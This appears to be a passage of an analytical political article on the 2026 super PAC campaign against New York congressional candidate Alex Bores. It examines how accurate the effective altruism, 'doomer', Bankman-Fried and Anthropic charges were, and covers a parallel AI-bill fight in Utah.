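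The Palantir attack was obviously vulnerable because one of Leading the Future's announced backers, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir and supports Donald Trump. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the Republican affiliate, and not to Think Big. That may be accurate, but both committees belong to the network Vlasto helps run, so a donor to either one supports the network. Five current and former Palantir employees called the campaign against Bores opportunistic, and some thought it misrepresented his work, according to Fast Company's *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores*.

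Think Big continued anyway. In early February, Leading the Future posted another ad on social media, this one about Palantir employees who were donating to Bores. A later digital ad opened with a narrator saying, "It's black and white: Alex Bores' tech company works for ICE". This wording was easier to defend than January's because the claim was about Palantir, but it implied that Bores was still connected to the company, which he had left seven years earlier. Developments Today's *The Campaign Against a Former Employee* quotes another, less careful line, "ICE is powered by Bores's tech".

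Bores and his allies attacked their opponents in return. In a statement about the January advertisement, he described his opponents as "AI Goliaths" and called NY-12 ground zero for a movement against them. In February, days after Anthropic announced its gift to Public First Action, Jobs and Democracy PAC released an advertisement with the line "Right-wing billionaires think they can buy this congressional seat". It accused the billionaires of propping up ICE raids and presented Bores as the only candidate who had stood up to them before. The counter-attack was fair on one point, since Lonsdale did help to found Palantir. It omitted that the two groups were fighting over AI law and that an AI company was helping to fund the network behind Bores.

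### The Bankman-Fried mailer

Bankman-Fried came up again in a Think Big mailer that reporters described on about 20 March. The mailer accused Bores of having taken more than $100,000 from the FTX founder's political network and said that "Bankman-Fried's buddies" were bankrolling him now, according to TokenPost's *Think Big PAC Targets NY Congressional Candidate Alex Bores*. TokenPost also said that state election filings confirmed the sum. The mailer presented Bores as out of touch with his constituents, according to TodayOnChain's summary of a report from the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk.

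The mailer made one claim about the past, the $100,000, and one about the present, the "buddies." *The Industry That Shared SBF's Donor Circles Is Now Using His Name* (Grigera Naón, 2026) traces the $100,000 to Bankman-Fried's donor network of 2022, the year Bores first ran for office. Bankman-Fried could hardly finance anybody from prison, so "buddies" had to mean people who had once moved in the same circles. The mailer could use that effective altruism connection against Bores without voters knowing what effective altruism was.

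As Grigera Naón's title suggests, the accusation was awkward given Leading the Future's own ties to the crypto industry through Fairshake. Those ties don't change the size of the donation to Bores, but they suggest that Think Big chose the subject because it would hurt him, since its own backers had shown no general objection to crypto money in politics.

### Doomer, or servant of the AI industry?

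By March, Vlasto was openly making the ideology version of the charge. He told *Politico* that anyone who looked "under the hood" would see that Bores belonged to a "'doomer' ecosystem", a term the magazine had to explain to its readers, along with effective altruism. He also made the capture version of the charge, saying that Anthropic and effective altruists owned Bores.

*Consider supporting Alex Bores* quotes the Bores campaign mocking its opponents for sending Manhattan Democrats mailers that called him a doomer, and for claiming that he secretly worked for the AI industry. "Doomer" is slang from an argument among people who follow AI, and other voters might not recognise it as an insult. The two accusations also conflict, as the ideology and capture versions of the charge usually do when they describe one person.

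The same passage used Leading the Future's threats, telling readers that the group had pledged $10 million to keep Bores out of Congress and wanted to "make an example" of him. Donors who might not give to a little-known assemblyman could give to spite a super PAC, and the campaign could rely on the group's own announcements as evidence of its motives.

The forum post was less accurate when it described the advertising in its own words. It claimed that Leading the Future's attack advertisements never mentioned Bores's support for AI safety, because the group's own position was so unpopular, but the December advertisement was about the RAISE Act. The post also described the super PAC as sponsored by Palantir, when the donor was one of the company's founders. The post's general point still holds, because after December the known broadcast advertising turned to other subjects.

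On the night of a televised debate in early June, less than three weeks before the primary, Think Big ran an advertisement that described Bores as "bought and sold" by corporate interests. Izaguirre (2026) reported in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated* that two pro-Bores advertisements answered it. The attack had some basis, because the rival network was by then spending heavily to support Bores, partly with money from people in the AI industry. But Think Big was also spending money from AI investors and executives.

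Leading the Future had meanwhile dropped much of its original complaint. By June it had endorsed the RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, though it still opposed Bores, who wrote the act. This is partly defensible, because Hochul had signed an amended version that industry allies described as much reduced, and a group can oppose a bill but accept the resulting law. The endorsement is harder to reconcile with the claim that Bores was a fanatic, since he had helped produce a law that his accusers now supported.

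A week before the vote, Bores gave his last answer to the whole campaign against him, calling the spending "a credential". In his article for *The Nation*, he recalled Franklin Roosevelt telling a crowd at Madison Square Garden in 1936 that he welcomed the hatred of the rich.

### How much of it concerned effective altruism?

The table sorts the known messages by charge. Several carried more than one, so they appear more than once.

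| Charge | What Leading the Future or Think Big said | Medium and date | Audience | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchwork of state laws | The RAISE Act was bureaucratic and would help China | Statement, 17 November 2025 | Reporters | None |
| | It would "CRUSH innovation" and cost New York jobs | 42-second advertisement, December 2025 | New Yorkers, perhaps also the governor's office | Just under $120,000 |
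| Effective altruist or doomer | "Proponents of effective altruism" attended a fundraiser that Bores co-hosted | The same December advertisement | As above | Part of the same sum |
| | Bores wanted to appease "doomer supporters" | Statement, January 2026 | Reporters | None |
| | Bores belonged to a "'doomer' ecosystem" | Interview, published March 2026 | Reporters | None |
| | Bores was a doomer | Mailers, date not reported | Manhattan Democrats | Not reported |
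| Bankman-Fried | A jumpsuit, and a question about who should shape AI safety | The same December advertisement | As above | Part of the same sum |
| | More than $100,000 from his network, and his "buddies" paying now | Mailer, March 2026 | Voters in NY-12 | Not reported |
| Palantir and ICE | Bores made money building technology for ICE | Television and digital advertisement, January 2026 | Voters in NY-12 | $326,000 at the outset |
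| | Palantir employees were giving to Bores; his "tech company" worked for ICE | Online spots, from February 2026 | Voters online | Not reported separately |
| Anthropic or the AI industry | Anthropic and effective altruists owned him | Statement by Vlasto | Not reported | None |
| | He secretly worked for the AI industry | Mailers, date not reported | Manhattan Democrats | Not reported |
| | Corporate interests had "bought and sold" him | Debate-night advertisement, June 2026 | Viewers in New York | Not reported |

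Only the December advertisement is known to have presented the words "effective altruism" to voters. It accounts for about 1.5 per cent of the roughly $8 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores, by the count in Fortune (2026). The share spent on the effective altruism charge was slightly smaller, because most of the advertisement's 42 seconds dealt with something else.

Adding the mailers would raise the figure, though probably not by much. Even if Think Big spent $600,000 on the doomer and Bankman-Fried mailers together, everything that touched on effective altruism would still come to less than a tenth of the $8 million. The estimate could be wrong if a later advertisement brought the subject back, since more than $6 million of the spending came after winter. Judging by Izaguirre's account, the debate-night advertisement did not bring it back.

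The charge was much more prominent in what Vlasto told journalists. He used "doomer" in his January statement and again in the interview with *Politico*, where he presented it as the truth behind the campaign. Using the charge mainly with journalists makes sense if the aim was to make other politicians wary, because legislators and their staff read political news and know what a doomer is or can find out. Vlasto's spending decisions suggest that he thought the ICE issue would be more effective for defeating Bores himself.

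Reporters could face the charge too. When Transformer questioned Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, for *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, he responded by citing the outlet's funding from effective altruists. That funding is relevant to readers of Transformer's many articles about Leading the Future, but citing it does not answer a question about where a non-profit's money went.

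### Campaign advertisements without AI

Ads in races outside Manhattan did not mention AI either. Shortly before the first congressional primaries of 2026, NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* reported that none of the ads either network was running mentioned AI. That was slightly too broad, since the December ad against Bores had been about an AI law, but it was true of the races the article described. In Illinois, Think Big was spending more than $1 million each on two former members of Congress, Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean, and praising them for voting for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law.

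Public First's side also left AI out of its message. In North Carolina it spent more than $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, presenting her as a progressive fighter against immigration raids and Trump. It could have campaigned on AI, since a proposed data centre was an issue in the district and Foushee sat on a congressional task force on AI. Brad Carson told NBC News that AI was not the first thing on every voter's mind and that worries about the cost of living and corruption were "inseparable" from it. That is a decent reason to talk about the economy, but a weaker one for leaving AI out altogether.

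The pattern lasted until the general election. For Bellingcat, an investigative group that works from public records, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for or against congressional candidates. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* found that these campaigns often did not mention AI. Think Big praised a Democrat in Utah because he had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, while American Mission promoted Gober in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's affiliates also adjusted their view of Trump to suit the audience.

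The word "often" allows for exceptions, and online video does not include mailed ads. Still, the two investigations make it unlikely that Think Big treated Bores as a special case. NBC News points out that groups that lobby on Israel or the environment have long done the same. The Bores race was unusual in that paid advertising mentioned effective altruism at all.

### The anonymous accounts

Other material appeared online without Leading the Future's name on it. In June 2026, Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers internet culture, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, linked Build American AI to two accounts on X. One, "Doomers are dumb", ridiculed people who worry about AI, and the other, @JonathanDoomer, posed as one of them.

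The newsletter Obsolete quotes their description of what @JonathanDoomer posted. The account replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911", two weeks before an attack on property belonging to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Another post compared Altman to a caterpillar that kills insects and wears their remains. The account also said an AI apocalypse was less than a year away and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centres' cooling systems.

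Critics claimed more than this evidence supports. Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* said the posts showed the network inciting violence while posing as its own opponents. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign asking politicians to refuse the super PAC's money, repeated the accusation with the word "allegedly". The posts that Obsolete describes are menacing, but they don't call for attacks on anyone. Some read like crude parody, which can still damage the people it imitates if readers think it is real.

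The link is better established than the motive. According to Transformer, Build American AI admitted within days that an "outside vendor" was behind multiple anonymous accounts that Lorenz and the Midas Project had exposed. The admission does not establish whether anyone at the network approved the posts or even read them. Tech Oversight Project says that almost the only people who spread the accounts' material were Leading the Future affiliates, including Vlasto, and an OpenAI executive, Jason Kwon. If so, Vlasto at least knew of the material, though he may not have known who paid for it.

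### Acutus

The evidence about Acutus, an automated news site, is more detailed but less direct. In April, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI received an email from a "Michael Chen", who said he was a reporter for The Wire by Acutus and would conduct interviews only in writing. Johnston (2026) looked for him and concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that he was almost certainly software. The site had published 94 articles in under four months without a byline or a named editor. An AI-text detector classed 69 per cent of them as wholly AI-generated and another 28 per cent as partly so.

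Such detectors make mistakes, but Johnston also read the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. It contained a button labelled "Generate Story Draft", a box for suggesting questions to an "AI interviewer" and a record of how each article was produced, all of which would be hard to explain on a site with human reporters. The automated reviewer's final verdict on 42 of the articles was that they needed revision, but the operators published them anyway.

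Acutus is connected to Leading the Future indirectly, through Patrick Hynes, who runs the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs. Only four posts on X had linked to Acutus, and Hynes had written or shared two of them. Novus listed Moffatt's consulting firm, Targeted Victory, as a client. About 15 per cent of the site's articles dealt with AI, and they criticised Anthropic, states that regulate AI, and activists whose rhetoric the site blamed for violence against OpenAI. Johnston doesn't mention any article about Bores.

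Any one of those links could be innocent, since public relations and consulting firms have many clients. Johnston wrote that the super PAC "may be" using the site, and Futurism, covering the story, called the connections "not a smoking gun". Johnston also had a personal stake, because an anonymous account that he attributes to the same political operation had targeted him.

Leading the Future then supplied some of the missing evidence in its denial. It said it had not known of Acutus before the article and did not use it, but that a third-party vendor appeared to have done so "without our knowledge". The super PAC, which said it had dropped the vendor, thus conceded that someone working for it had apparently used the site and disputed only whether it knew. Acutus had published nothing further by August, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026).

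OpenAI says that it has never funded Leading the Future or Build American AI and that Greg Brockman gave his money in a personal capacity. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, also denied that any part of the network had received money from the company. But Leamer told Transformer in a text message in May that four entities were funding his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He may have meant Brockman, OpenAI's president, although the company says that the Brockmans have not given to Build American AI either. The donors' names are undisclosed, so outsiders cannot check who is right.

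## How accurate was the claim that Bores belonged to an effective altruist network?

Vlasto's claim that Bores belonged to a "'doomer' ecosystem" is hard to check because it's unclear what counts as belonging to one. Leading the Future's more specific claims, about donors, party guests and Anthropic, are easier to check. Most of them have some basis in fact but go further than the evidence supports.

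### Donors from AI safety

In the last three months of 2025, Bores took in about $420,000 from donors affiliated with AI safety groups, many of which grew out of effective altruism. Employees of major AI companies gave another $364,000. *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* reported both figures but no total for the quarter, so they don't show what share of his money came from either group. The donors affiliated with AI safety groups were still a large bloc. One person could give at most $7,000, half for the primary and half for the general election, so the $420,000 came from at least 60 donors, or at least 120 if each gave only the primary half.

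Some of that money came through appeals on forums where effective altruists talk. On 20 October 2025, the day Bores announced his candidacy, an essayist urged readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong to give him $7,000 at once. LessWrong is a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, and it shares many readers with the Forum. The essayist asked readers to donate through a particular link so the campaign would know the money came from people who cared about AI safety, and warned that donations are public and might keep a reader from working in the Trump administration.

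The case for giving was a chain of estimates. Wise decisions by the US government, as opposed to unwise ones, might change the probability of an existential catastrophe by five percentage points. Congress might account for a tenth of the government's influence, and Bores might make Congress 2 per cent better on AI. The author then doubled the result, because Bores might go on to higher office:

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000

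Applied to the eight billion people now alive, one in 5,000 is 1.6 million lives on average. The author also guessed that $85,000 given on the first day would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. On those numbers, the $85,000 would save 16,000 lives on average, at about $5 each, whereas saving a life with malaria nets costs thousands of dollars. Anyone who believes the numbers has a powerful reason to give. But all of them are guesses. If Bores would improve Congress by only a fiftieth of what the author supposed, and the other figures are also slightly optimistic, most of the advantage over malaria nets disappears.

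The argument persuaded at least some readers. *Consider supporting Alex Bores* was written by a donor who gave the legal maximum after reading an essay on how cost-effective such a donation would be. By June, the donor was urging others to search their contacts for friends in the district. Others volunteered, including a LessWrong reader who spends about a fifth of the year in New York and went canvassing for the first time.

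Effective altruists did help to fund Bores, and they coordinated well enough to be called a "network". Vlasto's claim that Bores wanted state oversight of AI in order to appease "doomer supporters" is unsupported, and the dates count against it. The legislature had passed the RAISE Act three months before Nadler's seat came open, and the October essay gave the act as the main reason to support Bores. These donors were therefore responding to a bill that he had already passed, although a politician can anticipate such support.

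### Bankman-Fried's money in 2022

The money mentioned in Think Big's mailer came from Protect Our Future, the super PAC that had backed Carrick Flynn in Oregon. The Block's *Win some, lose some* (2022) listed Bores among the candidates the PAC endorsed that June, and CoinDesk used state election filings to confirm the amount, which was more than $100,000.

A Think Big spokesperson told CoinDesk that Bores "raked in" this money, which is misleading. The Block's *Here's how crypto-linked PACs are spending* explained that Protect Our Future was a hybrid committee, which could spend unlimited sums independently but give only limited sums directly to campaigns. New York's cap on direct gifts to an Assembly candidate was far below $100,000, so nearly all of this money must have been outside spending. Bores never held the money and could not legally direct how the committee used it.

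Still, Sam Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe co-hosted a fundraiser for him, according to The Intercept's *FTX-Backed PACs Expand the Crypto Lobby in Congress* (2022). That is a closer tie to the family than outside spending alone, because a candidate can turn down a fundraiser but can't stop a super PAC from buying advertisements.

The money may also have mattered a good deal. Bores won his 2022 primary by fewer than 500 votes. The October essay used a rule of thumb that $100 of advertising wins one extra vote in a primary that gets little attention. By that rule, $100,000 would have won about 1,000 votes, twice the margin. The rule is barely better than a guess, and the calculation assumes that the committee spent the money before the primary. Still, Think Big had some basis for saying that Bankman-Fried had helped to launch Bores's career.

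Bores was one of many politicians who received support from Bankman-Fried or other FTX executives. Protect Our Future raised and spent $28 million and supported 27 candidates, all in Democratic primaries, according to *Protect Our Future's Crypto Politics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In New York, it spent more than $100,000 on Antonio Delgado, the lieutenant governor, and several hundred thousand dollars each on two candidates for Congress, Josh Lafazan and Francis Conole, according to City & State's *A cryptocurrency billionaire is spending big in New York congressional primaries* (2022). CoinDesk counted 196 members of Congress who had received support from Bankman-Fried or other FTX executives, but among candidates for state office in New York it found only Bores and Delgado.

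Protect Our Future said it aimed to prevent pandemics, which fits Bores, who has since passed a bill on pandemic risk. Critics at the time suspected that the group's real aim was to win political allies for crypto. When Bores ran in the June 2022 primary, a candidate had reason to be wary of a billionaire's money but not yet to think it came from fraud, because FTX did not collapse until five months later.

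The mailer's claim that "Bankman-Fried's buddies" were now bankrolling Bores for Congress is unsupported. Think Big named no such person in its statement to CoinDesk. If moving in the same political circles is enough to make people "buddies", the word also fits Leading the Future's largest donors. In 2022 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave to GMI PAC, a crypto committee in which the FTX executive Ryan Salame was involved. GMI PAC gave $500,000 to another committee, which spent $491,000 on advertising for Jonathan Jackson, a House candidate in Chicago. Protect Our Future also spent $500,000 on Jackson in that race.

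### The party for Hochul

Think Big's first advertisement accurately repeated *The New York Times*'s report that "proponents of effective altruism" attended the Hochul fundraiser Bores co-hosted. The event raised $250,000, according to Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Hochul was deciding at the time whether to sign his bill. Supporters of a bill who raise that much for the governor at such a time are plainly hoping for something, and Think Big was entitled to point that out.

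But the bill's opponents were raising money for Hochul too. Ron Conway, one of Leading the Future's announced backers, and Tech:NYC, an industry association, had recently held fundraisers for her, according to The American Prospect. LittleSis, which tracks the connections of powerful people, found that Hochul received at least $202,000 from donors with ties to AI between July 2025 and January 2026. That total groups OpenAI and Anthropic with Coefficient Giving and the effective altruism movement, so it doesn't show which side gave more.

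The advertisement therefore described the guests accurately but misleadingly implied that effective altruists, backed in some way by Bankman-Fried, were shaping the state's AI policy through the governor. But a few days later, Hochul sent back a rewrite of the bill that gave the industry much of what it had asked for.

### What came from Anthropic

Vlasto's claim that Anthropic and effective altruists owned Bores runs together a company, its employees and its investors, who gave in different ways.

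Federal law bars corporations from contributing to candidates, so Anthropic could not give to Bores's campaign. It gave to Public First Action instead, on condition that none of the money went towards influencing an election. Only the first $20 million arrived before the primary. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing more by June. Its second gift came after Bores had lost. Anthropic had therefore supplied at most a quarter of what Public First Action said it had raised before the primary.

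Carson bristled at the idea that his group was Anthropic's tool. He told Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*, that it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything. This is good evidence against the charge that Anthropic controlled the group, but weak evidence against the charge about effective altruists, because they run or fund many of the organisations likely to give to such a cause. A spokesperson for Leading the Future told The New Republic, for *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, that Anthropic and its allies had spent $21 million on Bores through five "dark-money super PACs". Super PACs have to name their donors, but voters may learn very little from the name of a nonprofit like Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its own.

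The company's restriction did not apply to donations from Anthropic's employees. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reviewed federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 and found that 45 employees had given Bores a total of $254,000 directly. Five gave a combined $2.2 million to the Public First super PAC, in addition to Amodei's $1 million. Daniel Ziegler, a researcher at the company, gave $790,000 to Dream NYC, another committee supporting Bores. These donations total more than $4 million. Public First did not spend all of its share on Bores, but he was its main beneficiary in 2026.

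Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged about $3.5 million to support Bores. Larsen said his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats" to make examples of candidates. Voters may discount that explanation because he has a stake in a rival company, but neither a response to those threats nor a financial motive has anything to do with effective altruism.

OpenAI employees also supported Bores, although the company's president was helping to pay for the campaign against him. Mission Local found that 16 of them had given him $86,000. Two gave $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which spent nearly $300,000 supporting Bores, and another gave $200,000 to Dream NYC. These gifts don't fit the capture version of the charge well, because OpenAI employees have no obvious reason to pay for an advantage for Anthropic. Worry about the technology they were building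 would explain the gifts better, and that is closer to what the ideology version alleges.

Transformer's tally from early June shows a similar spread. Employees of Anthropic had given Bores $186,000, and employees of Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta had together given about $171,000. (The sum of the two is slightly less than *Politico*'s figure for a single quarter, so the two outlets must have counted differently.)

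People at Anthropic were thus a major source of support for Bores, as Leading the Future said, but the claim that they owned him is unsupported. Carson told Brown and his colleagues that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that Carson's side would win either way, which would be an odd thing to say if he had bought Bores.

### How the bill took shape

Bores turned to AI legislation in 2024. He told *Politico* that the Biden administration had obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies but that Washington seemed unlikely to make them binding. He approached Gounardes, who had already passed technology laws over the industry's objections, and drafted a bill. He wanted to avoid a repeat of what the tobacco companies did when they publicly denied that their products caused cancer, despite knowing that they did.

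Bores then took his drafts to contacts in the AI industry, which dismayed some allies. A start-up founder close to him recalled saying, "Brother, these are not your friends." Over many rounds of revision, he gave up several of the provisions the industry most disliked, including the outside audits.

The industry got more of what it wanted from Governor Kathy Hochul. In December 2025 she crossed out the text the legislature had passed and replaced it with language almost identical to SB 53, a California law from that autumn, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). A representative of Tech:NYC had recently told *The New York Times* that the association wanted the act to look more like California's law. Hochul then negotiated with the bill's sponsors for ten days.

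Accounts differ on how much the sponsors recovered in those ten days. According to an analysis in the New York Law Journal (2025), the signed law does not go substantively further than SB 53. Bores maintains that it is the strongest AI safety law in the country. In New York Editorial Board's *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026), he pointed to its more detailed safety plans and disclosures and to a new state agency that will collect data and suggest changes. He has an obvious interest in praising his own law, but the two views are compatible if one regards the extra paperwork as a difference of degree. Bores also said that the final version was weaker than the one the legislature passed, which was weaker than his earlier drafts.

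Specialists in AI policy also worked with Bores, and some of them may well have been effective altruists. But none of these accounts attributes a clause of the bill to them, whereas the clauses that were removed show the industry's influence. Leading the Future itself eventually accepted the result.

### Does the act depend on effective altruist ideas?

One test is whether somebody who rejects effective altruism could still have a good reason to vote for each provision. The movement's more distinctive ideas include treating distant strangers as equal to one's neighbours, ranking causes by how much good a dollar does, and, for many members, giving great weight to small chances of enormous losses or to people not yet born. The October essay depends on several of these ideas, but the RAISE Act depends on none. A legislator who cares only about New Yorkers alive today can want to know that a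 company has a plan for preventing a mass-casualty attack. In *The Nation*, Bores described the requirements as "basic transparency that most industries take for granted". Even the June text's ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" used a standard familiar from negligence law.

The act passed both houses by very wide margins, which supports the same conclusion, since very few New York legislators can have been effective altruists.

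It is reasonable to think that effective altruist donors influenced which problem Bores took up, even though his solution doesn't require anyone to share their philosophy. They had spent a decade funding research and advocacy that made AI catastrophe a respectable subject for legislation. A legislator who wanted to regulate AI in 2025 could have started with job losses, biased hiring software or chatbots that harm children, all of which most voters would have put ahead of rogue machines. Bores has worked on other AI questions, including two laws on AI in political advertising, but his best-known bill dealt with catastrophes.

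### What Bores says he believes

Bores has been much more open about the dangers of AI than about effective altruism. In his May interview with the New York Editorial Board, the journalist Ben Smith asked for his "p-doom", a half-joking term for the probability that AI causes an apocalypse. Bores wouldn't give a number, but he said it was high enough to concern the federal government and agreed that it was at least in whole percentage points. He said the median AI researcher puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent, which he thought reasonable. A large 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues produced medians of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded, so he was quoting the higher result.

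Smith also asked Bores whether he agreed with Yudkowsky's recent book, which argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. Bores said no; he had read it with interest but disagreed with some of its calculations. He estimated that 80 per cent of Americans see both benefits and harms in AI and want a say in it, while a tenth want to reverse its development and another tenth want to "let it rip". He placed himself in the 80 per cent. He said he used AI all the time and hoped it would help people with autoimmune diseases such as his mother's multiple sclerosis.

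When Smith observed that much of the outside money supporting him came from people associated with Anthropic, Bores agreed and said that employees of almost all the companies supported him too. Nobody mentioned effective altruism in that exchange. In a statement to Brown and colleagues, Bores listed "AI safety advocates" among his supporters, alongside teachers, tech workers and progressive activists. In these answers he neither claimed nor denied a connection to the movement, which is natural for a candidate who needs its donors but doesn't need to be associated with it.

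"Doomer" is accurate in its broadest sense, since Bores thinks AI might cause human extinction and wants the government to act on that possibility. It is misleading if it means a member of a paranoid fringe, as Vlasto seems to have intended, because Bores rejected the best-known statement of that fringe's position and supported a law that allows companies to keep building AI.

### What voters could fairly have wanted to know

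Leading the Future could have made a better case than it did. Bores's record fits the interests of effective altruists unusually well. Besides AI, the movement's main concerns include pandemics and the treatment of farm animals. Bores has legislated on pandemic risk, supports public funding for plant-based and cultivated meat, and opposes the legal exemptions that protect factory farms. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that he had staff who shared the movement's outlook, but did not name any. None of this makes him a member, and a politician can care about animals without having heard of the movement. But someone who looked at his priorities and his donors together could reasonably see an affinity.

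That affinity could matter to a Manhattan voter. Many of Bores's donors lived elsewhere and had chosen him because they expected him to make AI safety his first concern in Congress. A voter who shared that concern would count it in his favour, while one who wanted him to focus on rents might not. Think Big could accurately have told voters that people who fear AI may kill everyone had given Bores a great deal of money, and that he took their fear seriously. The claim that he belonged to their network, in the sense of answering to it, required evidence that they had directed any of his actions, and Leading the Future never produced any.

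## Which other state legislators met the same charge?

Doug Fiefia, a first-term Republican in the Utah House of Representatives, is the clearest case outside New York. Like Bores, he worked in technology before politics, first as a salesperson at Google and then as the manager of a team that helped companies use its early AI model. The experience convinced him that Big Tech was not interested in "doing right for the human race", according to AP's *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI* (2026). When he wrote an AI bill, his critics told Republicans that effective altruists were behind it, but they described the movement rather differently from how it was described to Manhattan Democrats.

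### Utah's HB 286

Fiefia introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, in January 2026. It would have required large AI developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, report serious safety incidents to the state and refrain from punishing employees who raised concerns. It closely followed SB 53, the California law that Governor Hochul had also copied when she rewrote the RAISE Act. A Utah House committee passed it unanimously.

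The Trump administration then intervened on 12 February with a one-sentence objection in the White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as an unusual intervention in a state's affairs, since the White House gave no legal reason. The objection did not mention effective altruism either. The bill died without a floor vote before the session closed on 6 March. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported that fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump to defend state AI laws as consistent with conservative principles, and that supporters of the bill put up billboards attacking David Sacks.

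The effective altruism charge came afterwards, in an article in the conservative newsletter The Dossier. *The AI Safety Racket* said that "leftist ideologue operatives" with ties to effective altruism had used children as cover for regulating AI in Republican states. It called the movement "a power acquisition strategy dressed in utilitarian language" and presented Fiefia as someone the network had recruited. The article appeared too late to have helped kill HB 286. It was more useful as a warning to Republicans elsewhere, and it also listed bills in Nebraska, Texas, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee.

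### How much of the Utah story was true?

The evidence that people from effective altruism worked on the bill itself is stronger in Utah than in New York. Nick Beckstead runs the Secure AI Project, one of the two main backers of Utah's HB 286. He spent seven years at Open Philanthropy and also led Bankman-Fried's charitable foundation until FTX collapsed. The Dossier left out his role at the foundation, which is more damaging. His group hired Greg Curtis, a former Republican Speaker of the Utah House, to lobby for the bill, and helped commission a poll in which 91 per cent of Republicans supported it. Encode AI, the other main backer, acknowledges that it helped "craft" policy in Utah.

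The Dossier put most weight on a $10,000 cheque that Encode gave Fiefia's campaign on 14 January, five days before he introduced the bill. "The timing was not a coincidence," it wrote. But *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* (Jenkins, 2025) reports that Fiefia was already leading a national task force on state AI policy the previous September, and one of the Secure AI Project's analysts had registered to lobby in Utah in October, so the work began well before the cheque. Utah's legislature also opens its session in January and bars donors from giving to legislators while it sits, which is reason enough to give just beforehand. The donation shows that Encode wanted Fiefia to succeed, but it is poor evidence that Encode bought a bill.

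The claim that Dustin Moskovitz funded Encode is even weaker. It depends on Encode's funding from the Future of Life Institute, which The Dossier placed in a donor network "anchored" by Moskovitz. But the institute's largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin.

Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the actor who flew to Salt Lake City to testify for the bill, does have a real connection to effective altruism. He spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2017, and his wife, Tasha McCauley, had been on the board of a leading effective altruist organisation. Parents also testified at the legislature about chatbots that they said had groomed and harmed their children, and The Dossier did not suggest that the parents were effective altruists.

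Its better objection was that the bill's supporters promoted it as child protection when it covered much more. This was fair, as the bill's text shows. Dan McCay, the state senator whose seat Fiefia was seeking, made the same objection to AP without mentioning anyone's philosophy. He pointed to the rules on whistleblowers and public disclosure, and said the bill would have driven Utah "out of the AI innovation business".

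The newsletter also claimed that the bill served Anthropic's competitive interests. Yet it reported that HB 286 applied to developers of the most powerful models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which includes Anthropic. Any company already complying with SB 53 would have spent fairly little on Utah's paperwork, but that was as true of OpenAI and Google. The people behind the bill were also accused of being "censors", but none of the provisions that The Dossier described would have regulated what a company's models could say.

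### Fiefia's race for the Senate

Fiefia made AI a centrepiece of his campaign against McCay. In April, Leading the Future endorsed McCay in its first group of state legislative candidates, all of them Republicans, according to The Hill's *Pro-AI network Leading the Future* (2026). It is unclear whether the group spent anything on his behalf, and the group is not known to have called Fiefia an effective altruist or a doomer. McCay came closest to doing so when he told AP that he was "very skeptical of anyone trying to scare society into regulations". That could be a complaint about doomers, but politicians have said much the same about rules on food additives.

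Fiefia responded by attacking the money, including what Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* summarised as AI super PAC and "tech oligarch" money. He beat McCay decisively in the Republican primary on 23 June, the day Bores lost in Manhattan. He won the seat in November with about 55 per cent of the vote in preliminary results, according to KSL's *From Tonga to Utah's Capitol*.

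That is an encouraging record for a legislator who defied a president of his own party over AI, but it's weak evidence about the effect of the charge, which most voters in the district may never have heard. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026), McCay blamed his defeat on high prices, anger at incumbents and his own bill giving about $1 billion in subsidies to bring professional hockey to downtown Salt Lake City, outside his district. A lobbyist added that McCay had lost some conservatives by pushing to change the state flag. The president of the Utah Senate lost his primary the same night, after a row over a data centre. Fiefia said the subjects voters raised most often were affordability, growth and protecting children online.

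### Left-wing money

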